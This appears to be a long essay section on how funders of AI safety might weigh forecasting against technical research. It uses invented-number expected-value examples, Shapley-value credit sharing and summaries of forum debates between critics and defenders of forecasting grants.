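The flat spread represents the beliefs of someone who knows almost nothing about the problem, and a funder who knows more should use that knowledge. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the virus appeared. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million plainly wouldn't have produced and distributed a vaccine, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

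The table shows what five extra person-years are worth under different assumptions. Only the stated assumption changes in each row.

| Assumption | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| Running example | 1.1 |
| Upper limit is 10,000,000 person-years | 0.87 |
| Others will do 500 person-years, not 5,000 | 10.8 |
| Difficulty is between 4,500 and 5,500 | 50 |
| Difficulty is between 3,000 and 4,500 | 0 |
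| 90% chance that no solution exists | 0.11 |
| Difficulty is at least 50,000 | 0 |
| Doubling the staff adds only 41% more useful work | 0.54 |
| Every person-year removes 1/10,000 of the problem | 5.0 |

A tenfold error in estimating how much work others will do changes the result almost tenfold, while a tenfold error in the upper limit changes it by about a fifth, because the result depends only on the limit's logarithm. The amount of work others will do is also easier to estimate, since a funder can count the people now working on the problem and project future numbers from that.

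The two rows for a nearly solved problem give very different values for adding five people. If the work already planned will almost certainly solve the problem, five more people add nothing to the chance of success. If that work might stop just short, they are worth about 50 times as much as in the running example. So before funding a research group because it says it is close to a solution, a funder needs to know whether the group would succeed without the money.

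A problem can be hopeless because it has no solution or because solving it would take far more work than anyone can do in time. Failure so far is evidence for both possibilities. If a funder starts with even odds that the problem is solvable and 5,000 person-years bring no solution, the chance that it is impossible rises to about 63%. But this calculation treats all effort as alike, and researchers may have spent those years on a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who must spend resources to think up new approaches, some valid and some flawed, without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard. When an approach fails, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. The best strategy is to alternate between new approaches and abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned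 approach. A long failure by one method should therefore reduce the funder's confidence in that method more than their confidence that the problem can be solved.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of effort as typical, close to the 7.5% in the running example. A problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the effort for the same 10% chance, and the post argues that few solvable problems are that hard. It makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation, which the mathematician Richard Hamming said Bell Labs never worked on for that reason. In the comments, the author gives a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem at least a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, unless there is strong evidence that it is very hard. Another commenter thinks less than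 1% is reasonable, because by then the student has probably tried every tool they know. Researchers disagree in much the same way about whether anyone has a workable plan for aligning very capable systems.

Some work has to happen in order. A team can't test a monitor on a new model until somebody has trained the model, and hiring more people won't shorten the training run. If time is the only limit, extra staff achieve nothing. The row for doubling the staff covers a milder case, in which useful work grows with the square root of the number of people and the value of the extra staff falls by half. The last row covers repetitive work, in which each person-year achieves the same amount and nobody has to wait for a breakthrough. Checking a large codebase for known flaws might be like this.

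### Replaceability and earlier solutions

The formula already accounts for the possibility that someone else solves the problem, through the 5,000 person-years of other work. A funder who also discounts the 1.1 microdooms because another group would probably have found the answer counts that possibility twice.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the five researchers would have worked on this problem anyway, at another laboratory or with another donor's money. If so, the grant adds fewer than five person-years to the total. Hazem guesses that 30% of a new researcher's contribution wouldn't have happened otherwise, but says he could find no measurements. At 30%, the grant adds 1.5 person-years and averts 0.33 microdooms. As evidence that researchers aren't fully replaceable, he cites applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which have been growing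 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in the field has been growing only 1.25-fold. But if there are more applicants for each job, each is probably easier to replace, unless few of them are good enough.

Whoever creates a job is usually harder to replace than whoever takes it. If three equally good people with nothing else to do apply for one post, any one of them could turn it down without loss, but without the employer there would be no post. A funder who pays for new positions can therefore have a larger counterfactual impact than the researchers who fill them. A grant may also change what other funders do. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, assumes that it doesn't, but admits that the assumption could be wrong in either direction. A grant can attract more money to a field, or it can make other donors feel that they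 are no longer needed. If those donors give elsewhere, he suggests counting their money at, say, 80% of its value when the new use is nearly as good.

The same essay argues that research nobody does now will usually happen later, so the benefit of extra work is an earlier solution. If the field is doing *R* person-years of work a year when it solves the problem, one extra person-year brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years. With 1,000 person-years a year, the funder's team of five would bring it forward by 0.005 years, or about two days.

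Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of nuclear fusion research by multiplying the yearly benefit of a solution by the chance of success, then dividing by yearly spending and by the natural logarithm of the factor by which total spending might have to grow. He supposes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. On these assumptions, each extra dollar spent on research produces about $22 of benefit.

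Getting a solution two days sooner reduces AI risk only if there is danger during those two days. Suppose the failure brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in every year that companies run powerful systems without the solution, and that the solution arrives after such systems do. With the same adoption and share removed, getting it two days (about 0.005 years) sooner averts 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.005, or one microdoom. If the solution would have come well before the danger, getting it two days sooner averts almost no risk. The figure of 1.1 microdooms applies when there is a single deadline, and the extra work helps by moving the solution from just after it to just before. A funder should use whichever calculation fits the danger and not add the two.

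### Subtracting harm

Research can do harm even when it fails, so the funder subtracts *H* from the whole product instead of multiplying it by the chance of success. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, thinks that even worthless work does harm by distracting people, and that exaggerated results do more harm by creating false hope. Neither gives numbers, but even unlikely harm could matter. A 1 in 10,000 chance of raising the risk by one percentage point adds one microdoom of expected risk, which would cancel nearly all the value of the five person-years.

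A funder can't estimate such a small probability with any confidence, but they can ask how the project might speed up dangerous systems or falsely reassure people, and compare that with the alternatives. Forecasts can do harm too, so leaving out *H* for only one of the teams would bias the comparison.

### When a forecast and a technical result are both needed

Sometimes forecasting and technical research achieve nothing without each other. Suppose a technical team builds a filter that a company would install only if a forecast convinced it that the danger was close. Without the filter, the forecast would achieve nothing either, because the company would have nothing to install. Together, the two projects avert 10 microdooms. If either were missing, the other would avert none, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Adding the two impacts gives 20, twice what the projects achieved.

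*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends a different way of assigning credit, from cooperative game theory. A project's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order in which the projects could arrive. The forecast adds nothing if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. The filter's is also 5, and the two add up to the true total of 10.

The shares needn't be equal. If the company had some chance of installing the filter without the forecast, so that the filter alone averted 4 microdooms on average, the counterfactual impacts would be 10 for the filter and 6 for the forecast, and the Shapley values would be 7 and 3.

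Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total value produced. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if each would have done so without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact on whether the world got it. Sempere's method gives each of them half the credit, which is a more sensible way to divide it.

Counterfactual impact suits a marginal funding choice because it measures the difference that the choice makes. Suppose the filter is finished, and a funder can spend one more $2 million grant on either the forecast or another project that averts 7 microdooms. The forecast would avert 10, because the filter will exist whatever the funder does. A funder who used the forecast's Shapley value of 5 would choose the other project and avert 3 fewer microdooms. The forecast's Shapley value is also 10 if the funder treats the finished filter as part of the background.

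The Shapley value does better than a counterfactual that treats another funder's open decision as settled. Suppose two funders each have $2 million. They could pay for the forecast and the filter together, averting 10 microdooms, or each could fund a separate project that averts 7. If each assumes that the other will pay for half of the pair, each compares 10 with 7 and chooses the pair, so together they avert 10 instead of 14. With a Shapley value of 5 for each half of the pair, both would choose the separate projects. A correct counterfactual leads to the same choice if one funder would switch when the other withdrew, because together they would then avert 14 microdooms instead of 10. The two funders could avoid the mistake by talking to each other before either one commits.

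## The case for putting technical research first

Either kind of work can come out ahead in these calculations, depending on the inputs. People who would put technical research first think realistic inputs count against forecasting. In their view, forecasting has received a lot of money and shown few results, and better forecasts would rarely change what needs doing.

### A call to stop funding forecasting

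Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on 25 April 2026. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and had won a five-figure sum on Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He mainly criticizes the method associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which combines many people's probability estimates on well-defined questions.

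Abramovitch objects to asking how forecasting can improve decisions. He thinks people should start with a problem and then look for tools that might solve it, whereas supporters of forecasting, like promoters of cryptocurrency, start with a tool they believe in and look for uses. In AI safety, the problem might be that a company can't tell whether its model is deceiving it. Someone who started there would probably think of detection methods well before a forecasting tournament. But some problems begin with not knowing what will happen. One commenter has many important questions that need better forecasts, and thinks the trouble is that the field has been bad at turning money into good answers.

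Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He took his totals from the grant spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and commenters disputed parts of them. He had listed the Swift Centre among the groups that received millions of dollars, but the centre replied that it had not, and that it earned most of its money from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts to inform their decisions. Abramovitch accepted the correction and promised to change the post, though a later commenter noted that the claim was still there. Another commenter put AI-related forecasting at perhaps $10 million a year, but only by including projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. A third said that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025 alone.

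Even half of Abramovitch's total would be a lot to recover. With the running example's invented inputs, $100 million would buy 250 person-years of technical research and avert about 53 microdooms. A forecast that averts an additional 0.24 microdooms for every $10 million it could redirect would match that if it could redirect about $2.2 billion. If every funder followed the forecast and nobody else could have supplied it, $440 million would be enough.

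Abramovitch says that other causes can show results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. He finds hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, and he thinks that asking three smart people would often be more useful than a prediction market. A commenter who works with forecasts in economics replied that asking a few people is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting is how anyone knows it works. In that commenter's research, averaging several forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and five forecasts gave much of the benefit. Further adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error, or 24% of the original, so they helped, but less than averaging did.

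As another commenter pointed out, none of Abramovitch's successes is an advance in technical AI safety. Abramovitch works at Mechanize, an AI company, and considers his work there important for AI safety, but he spends much of his free time on animal welfare. His post is a better argument for moving money out of forecasting than for giving it to technical research. Supporters of technical research still have to show that it passes the same test. Filters that a company can install and attack in trials are at least the kind of concrete result he asks for.

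### Bets that should have paid off by now

Some funders back many risky projects in the hope that a few will succeed on a large scale, an approach called hits-based giving. Abramovitch accepts that forecasting may have been a reasonable bet of this kind, but says funders have to stop when the large success doesn't come. Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015, so the field has had more than ten years to produce one. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has also funded forecasting, replied that this is still too short a time to judge.

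The lack of visible successes is strong evidence against forecasting only if a success would have been visible. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder initially gave forecasting a 20% chance of succeeding, and thought success would have had an 80% chance of producing clear public results by now. Seeing none should lower the 20% to about 5%. If most of the benefits would be confidential, as the Forecasting Research Institute says of its own work, the chance of public results might be only 30%, and the funder's estimate should fall only to about 15%. Some commenters suggested that funders had funded the wrong kind of forecasting. Abramovitch answered that people say something similar after almost any poor funding decision.

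Abramovitch thinks forecasting keeps its funding partly because people enjoy it. They get to play a kind of game, be right when others are wrong, and feel that they are improving the world's knowledge while they move a market from 57% to 53%. For a funder splitting $10 million between two agendas, a correction of that size was worth about $32,000. In a 2024 comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, another forecaster admitted to having been "somewhat addicted" to two platforms and spending more time on them than seemed right on reflection. Lehmann also worries that enthusiasm is taking the place of evidence and wants funders to review forecasting grants rigorously, but disagrees that forecasting is overrated.

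Forecasters' enjoyment of their work is a reason to distrust their own estimates of its impact, though it doesn't show that the impact is small. Technical researchers can also enjoy their work and depend on grants, so a funder should ask both groups for outside evidence of their impact.

Forecasts can also damage the credibility of the people who make them. Abramovitch told a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post that he expects *AI 2027* to be wrong even if its timeline is doubled, and that AI safety advocates will then look like the boy who cried wolf. The forecaster he was talking to shares this worry but thinks many readers would be forgiving if an event that the scenario places in June 2027 happened in 2030.

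Some large funders had already moved part of the way towards Abramovitch's view. On 25 February 2026, two months before his post, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, where those grants presumably compete with technical research. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund that focuses mainly on technical safety and governance and treats forecasting as a supporting field.

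### Solving problems instead of predicting them

A forum user called Emrik made a more general argument in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, published on 5 November 2022. The Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for three claims: that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the start of 2043, that it would arrive by the start of 2100, and that, if it arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its future potential.

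Emrik feared that the prize would draw people away from looking for solutions. In a young field where nobody knows which approach is best, researchers should mostly follow their own judgement about what matters, and a large reward for one narrow task interferes with that. Emrik also pointed out that finding a cheap, working way to make AI systems do what people intend would itself change the fund's estimate of the risk.

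According to Emrik, forecasters mostly sort through what people already know, because checking an existing argument takes less effort than inventing a new one. Problem-solvers try ideas that usually fail, but everyone can use the ones that succeed. Someone could even predict everything about advanced AI correctly without making it any safer. Which work to fund is still an open question, because a new idea may be useless, and sorting old ones may stop a funder from backing the wrong project.

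Emrik also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a system. If that part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole system becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time deciding what to work on and 90% doing the work. Even if forecasts made the decisions instant, the researchers would get only about 11% more done. But a forecast can also improve the decision, and a bad decision can waste the other 90% of the time. For the funder at even odds between agendas S and L, perfect information raised the expected result by 38%. Amdahl's law limits the benefit of deciding faster, not of deciding better.

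Emrik also claims that forecasting runs into diminishing returns sooner than technical research, but offers no model for this. The running example provides some support. One forecast that is right 80% of the time added 1.2 microdooms and a second added only 0.24, while a fifth group of five technical researchers would add almost as much as the first group. But the second forecast adds so little because it answers the same question for the same funder. A forecast for a different decision could be worth as much as the first.

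### When a better estimate changes nothing

Emrik mainly argues that direct work on a problem may be the best choice across a wide range of probabilities, in which case narrowing that range would not change what to work on.

In the running example, $10 million of technical research averts about 5.4 microdooms when the failure it addresses has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 1.1 for each percentage point. Suppose that spending the money on pandemic preparedness instead would do as much good as averting 1.1 microdooms. The decision threshold is then a 1% chance of catastrophe. At 2%, the research does twice as much good as the pandemic work, and at 20% it does twenty times as much. A funder who is sure that any forecast would leave their estimate between 2% and 20% should fund the research without paying for a forecast, because even a tenfold change within that range would not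 affect the choice.

The argument works when every plausible forecast result would leave the funder's estimate on the same side of the threshold. A current estimate well above the threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the forecast would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.5%. The research would then avert only 0.54 microdooms, and switching to pandemic work would avert another 0.54. Multiplying that gain by the 5% chance gives 0.027 microdooms, about as much as $50,000 of extra research would avert. That might pay for a small survey. If the same forecast could steer $1 billion, and returns stayed proportional to spending, it would be worth about $5 million.

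The funder must also be choosing only one option. If they can split the money and returns diminish, a change in the forecast from 5% to 10% should lead them to move some of it, even though both figures are far above the threshold. The forecast must also not affect other decisions, such as how much to spend this year.

Many forecasts probably do fail to change decisions. Coefficient Giving asked applicants for forecasts that could guide action, and warned that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without clear policy implications for most individual actors. It is harder to know whether a funder can rule out estimates on the other side of the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A funder who took that as the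 total risk and attributed half of it to the failure in the example would estimate about 0.2% and should choose pandemic work, though the comparison is rough because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe. A commenter on *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, who remembered the figure as 1%, called even that ludicrous and said nobody should base decisions on it. A funder that confident could skip the forecast, but would be relying on their own estimate instead.

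Emrik weakened the argument a day after publishing it, having decided that the details of a particular case would usually matter more than these general points. The post deliberately left out the arguments for forecasting because readers already knew them. Emrik's revised claim was that forecasting is wasteful on the margin if a funder's estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to change that. The Future Fund's estimates might not have met this condition, in which case Emrik thought the fund should probably prioritise forecasting.

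### Choosing among safety agendas

The main reply to the robustness argument is that a funder can be certain that AI risk deserves the money and still not know which safety work to fund, like the funder at even odds between S and L. For that funder, perfect information about when advanced AI will arrive is worth 2.5 microdooms in choosing between the two agendas, even if it is worth nothing in choosing between AI and pandemics.

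The same is true of forecasts about how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose a funder thinks that deception by AI systems has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse by people has a 2% chance. If research on each is equally likely to succeed, $10 million averts about 3.2 microdooms when spent on deception research and 2.2 when spent on misuse research. If a new threat model reversed the two probabilities, the total risk would still be 5%, but the funder would avert 1.1 more microdooms by switching to misuse research.

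Emrik anticipated part of this reply, and suspected that the choice among safety approaches depends more on whether each approach is technically plausible than on when advanced AI will arrive. If agenda L turned out to be ten times less likely to work than the funder assumed, it would avert only 0.2 microdooms if AI came early and 0.8 if it came late. S would be better in both cases, so no forecast of the date could change the choice. Emrik prefers to learn whether a kind of work is worthwhile by doing it, which also produces some progress. The funder could well learn from a pilot project that L is hopeless, but would be much less likely to learn from it when advanced AI will arrive. If both agendas still looked plausible afterwards, the funder would need a forecast to choose between them.

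An agenda that helps regardless of when AI arrives would also reduce the need for a forecast. Suppose a third agenda averts 8 microdooms whether AI arrives early or late. The funder should then choose it unless the probability of early AI is above about 71%. A forecast that is right 70% of the time, which is worth 0.55 microdooms without the third agenda, becomes worth nothing. But if the third agenda averts only 7 microdooms, the forecast is worth 0.45, almost as much as without it. So a funder relying on an all-purpose agenda has to be fairly sure that it is nearly as good as the specialised ones, a technical judgement few funders can make on their own.

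## The case for funding forecasting

Supporters of forecasting argue that a lot of money depends on choices like the one between safety agendas. Josh Rosenberg, co-founder and chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this argument in a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, after disclosing his job as a conflict of interest. Governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. He believes forecasts are changing people's views, and if they are, he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that money on better estimates.

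### Leverage

A forecast costs about the same whether it guides $10 million or $1 billion in spending, so its value can grow with the budget it guides. By contrast, a technical team's results depend mostly on its own budget.

If a group of funders with $1 billion for AI safety spends 1% of it on forecasts, and returns are proportional to spending, the other $990 million has to achieve about 1.01% more to make up for the loss. In general, spending a share *s* on forecasts has to raise the value of the rest by *s*/(1 − *s*). In the running example, a forecast that was right 80% of the time raised the expected result by 3.7%, from 6.5 microdooms to 6.74, after allowing for uptake and other sources. This is well above the 1.01% needed. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the forecasts would be worth their cost as long as uptake was above about 11%.

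Diminishing returns make the test easier to pass. In the technical research example, removing 1% of the field's 5,000 person-years would lower the expected result by only about 0.26%.

The larger the share of resources spent on forecasting, the more it has to improve the work funded by the rest. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, suggested in a comment on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) that effective altruists might put 5% to 30% of their resources into forecasting, evaluation and strategy research for their own use. To break even, a 5% share has to make the remaining spending 5.3% more effective, and a 30% share has to make it 43% more effective. Perfect information about when advanced AI will arrive improved the result by only 38% for the funder at even odds, so a 30% share would have to improve many other decisions too.

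The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that forecasts could redirect all spending on AI. Laws, contracts and existing staff already commit much of it. If forecasts could influence only a tenth of the $990 million, they would have to improve that tenth by about 10%, so a gain of 3.7% would be far too small. Influencing more spending also increases the losses from bad forecasts. A funder with a $10 million budget who trusted a forecast at 80% when it was right only 60% of the time lost 0.1 microdooms, so a hundred such funders would lose 10.

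In the same 2024 discussion, a commenter called Habryka guessed that forecasts of AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money in the previous few years than any other research had. This is some evidence that forecasts steer a large budget, but it doesn't show that the money went somewhere better.

### Why Open Philanthropy started a programme

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made forecasting grants for years before it gave the field its own programme. Tereick, who led the programme, wrote that the funder had long seen forecasting as a way to better inform its own decisions as well as other people's. Its grantmakers often predicted the outcomes of grants they approved. When sceptics challenged the programme, Tereick confirmed that informing the funder's own decisions had been part of the motive for past grants. He added that forecasting had received only about 1% of the funder's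 spending, so it didn't have to become a multi-billion-dollar industry to justify the cost.

Several critics argued that if forecasts were useful, companies would pay for them. Tereick agreed that the lack of a large industry raised awkward questions. He also conceded that judgmental forecasting, which relies on people's judgement where data are too thin for a statistical model, had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. But statistical forecasting is already a large business in finance, marketing and sports, and he thought judgmental forecasting might be a harder problem that people could still solve. Research on how to do it well may also suffer from free-riding, because everyone benefits from the results and nobody wants to pay for them.

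As an example of free-riding, suppose a public forecast costs $300,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of 20 funders. It is worth $1 million to them together, but none of them would buy it alone. Michael Dickens instead suggested that an executive gets only a small part of the profit from a good forecast but all of the embarrassment if it exposes their own bad prediction. Another commenter asked why business owners don't pay for forecasts, since they would keep the profit. Free-riding doesn't answer that, because a company that commissions a private forecast of its own sales doesn't have to share it. Free-riding better explains why public forecasts of AI risk would be underfunded, since they benefit many people who will never be customers.

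The programme lasted just over two years. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million through its final call for proposals, on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. When it announced the programme's closure in February 2026, after the application deadline, it expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund was no longer active as of 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants through other funds, but its notice doesn't list them. Abramovitch, who welcomed the closure, expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in both 2026 and 2027.

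Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. It may have been disappointed with the results, or it may have wanted forecasting projects to compete with other work on the same problems. The closure is therefore only weak evidence against forecasting.

Some earlier grants should outlast the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes two grants, worth $10.08 million over three years, for work that includes estimating existential risks and finding early warning signs of them. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a third grant, of $1.071 million over two years, for a panel of AI experts. The funder had already classed this third grant under AI risk, the same area as technical safety research.

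### What Rosenberg thinks forecasts are for

Rosenberg defends only some kinds of forecasting. He says that prediction markets give people little reason to forecast unlikely or long-run events, and discourage them from sharing their reasoning, because a trader with a good argument can profit by keeping it private. Ordinary platforms also lack the kinds of experts governments are used to citing. His institute tries to fill these gaps by paying experts and superforecasters to answer questions directly.

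In his experience, the most helpful forecasts estimate what a policy would do, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Markets are poor at this because a government is more likely to adopt a safeguard when it expects an attack. Traders could therefore rightly think an attack more likely in a world with the safeguard, even if the safeguard helps. A panel can instead estimate the risk in the same world with and without the safeguard. For the funder choosing between agendas S and L, this kind of forecast would estimate the numbers in the table instead of the probability that AI comes early. If the funder thought AI equally likely to come early or late, they would switch to L if it turned out to avert more than 11 microdooms when AI comes late, instead of the 8 in the table.

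Forecasts can also help people decide whose view of AI to trust. Economists strongly influence policy on AI's economic effects. Some researchers at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, think top economists are badly mistaken about the near term, while others expect them to be fairly accurate. Rosenberg wants a record of what each group predicts, so that governments can check it when they later spend billions on the problem.

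Such a record is more informative when the schools' predictions differ widely. If one school gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 30%, someone who trusts both equally should raise their trust in the first school from 50% to 73% if the event happens, and lower it to 22% if it doesn't. If the predictions were 60% and 50%, the event would raise their trust in the first school only to about 55%. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran into this problem. Rosenberg reports that people who disagreed about AI's impact turned out not to be divided over progress on existing AI benchmarks, so knowing who predicted the benchmarks best wouldn't do much to settle their disagreement.

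Readers may read too much into early results. In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of a small survey of AI predictions noted that people who expected advanced AI before 2030 had scored about as well as people who expected it later. The organiser thought some readers were giving too much weight to the top scorers' ranks, given how few questions the survey had.

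Rosenberg concedes several other problems. Typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and his institute is still working out which forecasters people should trust instead. Few of the experts it surveys expect the kind of transformation that AI companies' leaders describe, so it is hard to test the two views against each other fairly. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, but on many topics nobody has done that research. It is also still difficult to match policy forecasts to what decision-makers need. Overall, the impact has been far from what he had hoped, and he is uncertain whether it will be large enough in future.

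He is more optimistic about the next few years, partly because he expects AI systems to make good forecasts much cheaper, and partly because most efforts to serve decision-makers directly are only a few years old.

### What to compare forecasting with

Abramovitch compared forecasting with campaigns that free hens from cages and charities that prevent malaria. Rosenberg thinks forecasting is more like the work of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, or of think tanks that study AI policy. The benefits of such organisations are spread over many users and hard to measure. Rosenberg admits that most attempts to evaluate them have disappointed him, and he would like his own institute to do better.

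One critic replied that although the institute's benefits are hard to measure, it could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work made the change. This is close to the calculation in the running example. The critic also saw no reason to prefer the institute to anything else with diffuse benefits.

Another commenter thought Rosenberg's reply would be mostly empty without its arguments about AI. The commenter argued that if the value of forecasting lies in AI, it should compete with every other AI safety grant and meet a higher standard. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of his institute's funding has gone to AI projects. He argued that "AI measurement" should be funded alongside governance, technical research and training new people, because evidence about timelines, risks and policies makes the other work more effective.

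Think tanks are a reasonable guide to what evidence of success should look like for forecasting, so it would be unfair to expect a count of lives saved. But the comparison with think tanks doesn't determine how much success is enough. However forecasting is classified, a funder with $2 million for AI safety who pays for forecasts has less to spend on technical research, and so has to compare what additional money would achieve in each. Rosenberg's portfolio argument supports spending something on measurement, but the right amount still depends on how much the next forecast would improve the other work.

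Forecasting may help a team even if nobody acts on the forecasts, a benefit this comparison could miss. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, found that almost everyone interviewed valued the process more than the forecasts. To produce a probability, analysts had to choose useful questions, break their reasoning into parts and discuss disagreements openly. But these habits matter only if they improve decisions, and a cheaper exercise might also produce them.

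### Influence that outsiders can't check

Rosenberg says the institute shares its case studies with its funders, who judge their value, because most of the details are confidential. He hopes to publish more of them. Other readers have to decide how much weight to give his claim of influence, since he benefits if they believe it.

A reader can weigh the institute's claim that it improved an important decision by asking how likely its chief executive would be to say so if it were false. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% probability that the claim is true. If it is true, there is perhaps a 95% chance that the chief executive would make it. If it is false, the chance might still be 60%, because advisers can sincerely mistake polite attention for influence. With these invented numbers, the claim should raise the reader's probability from 30% to about 40%. If the improvement would be worth 10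 microdooms, the reader should credit the institute with about 4, or fewer if the advice could also have made the decision worse.

Accepting the claim of influence in full would mean assuming that nobody makes such claims mistakenly, but funders would have to be certain that the influence never happened to count it as zero. Giving it no weight would also push them towards work with visible results and away from advice on sensitive decisions, where confidentiality is normal.

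Evidence that a forecast influenced a decision deserves more weight if it would be hard to produce otherwise. One commenter believed that AI companies were paying the institute for forecasts to use in safety planning. A paying client probably expects some benefit, though a company might also pay to look careful. The best evidence would come from a decision-maker who recorded a plan before seeing the forecast and can show a funder how the plan changed. Funders should be equally cautious when a technical team says a company has privately adopted its method.

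### Finding talented people

Forecasting might also be worth funding because it helps identify people with good judgement. A commenter who made this case cited Joel Becker, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, who later worked at METR studying how much AI helps people work. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, was another example. Public scores let people without the usual credentials demonstrate good judgement, and when money is plentiful, finding such people may be harder than paying them.

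Sceptics asked whether forecasting had helped these people or whether they would have succeeded anyway. One lawyer replied that he could never have worked with Epoch without his record as one of the best forecasters on the platform Metaculus. He later co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. A sceptic objected that this was just a forecasting record leading to a forecasting job, but the lawyer said most of the report was research and data collection. His is only one case, but it is better evidence than a list of successful forecasters because he can explain why he would have missed the opportunity without his forecasting record.

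The test may also be less useful within AI safety than outside it. Lifland guessed, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of the field's full-time staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If so, a high score would do little to distinguish the best of them from the rest, though it could still identify a promising lawyer or student whom the field would otherwise overlook.

A forecasting tournament that finds a good researcher doesn't pay their salary, so its benefit is how much more they achieve than whoever would otherwise have had the job. In the running example, a person-year of technical research averts about 0.22 microdooms, so a recruit who achieved twice as much as the person they displaced would avert an extra 0.22 a year. A $2 million tournament would match the technical team's 1.1 microdooms if it found one such person who stayed for five years and whom nobody would have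 found otherwise. That seems possible, but organisations can already recruit from public rankings, and a new tournament should get credit only for the people those rankings miss.

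## The case for funding only some forecasting

Abramovitch and Rosenberg disagree about whether to fund forecasting, but neither thinks philanthropists should put much more money into general prediction markets. One commenter in the debate over Abramovitch's essay noted that a poor record could mean either that forecasting can't be useful and funders should stop paying for it, or that it could be useful and they should move the money to people working out how. Supporters of funding only some forecasting draw the second conclusion, so they have to explain which forecasts are worth funding.

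### Deep analysis and crowd estimates

Eli Lifland has held a version of this position since at least 2024. When Open Philanthropy opened its forecasting programme that year, he judged that most of its past forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. He excluded organisations such as Epoch from this judgement because he considered them closer to AI research. His criticism was of platforms and tournaments where many people each spend a little time on a question and have little reason to explain their answers. He saw little public benefit per dollar from Metaculus and INFER, which Open Philanthropy had supported, and doubted that their private influence made up for it. One AI tournament on Metaculus had attracted few forecasters, and he guessed that it had significantly improved almost no important decisions.

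Lifland belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he was criticising his own field. He later said he had probably been too harsh on projects unrelated to AI.

Lifland thinks specialist knowledge matters more as forecasting questions become more specialised and complex. Superforecasters earn their records mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics. Deciding whether to fund an organisation also involves a forecast, and he expects grantmakers to be much better at it than superforecasters. Chess is an extreme case, where an expert will obviously predict the best move better than a superforecaster. He isn't sure where long-run questions about AI fall between geopolitics and chess. To estimate the risk from a particular AI threat, he would ideally recruit people who know the subject and have a better record than 90% of superforecasters.

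By 2026 Lifland had moved to the kind of work he preferred. He was more excited about *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's long research reports, which he valued more for their frameworks than for their numbers. He still thought crowd forecasts could become quite useful as advanced AI gets closer, because important questions will be easier to define and forecasters will have better trends to extrapolate. His ranking favours his own project, though he says he changed projects because he already held this view.

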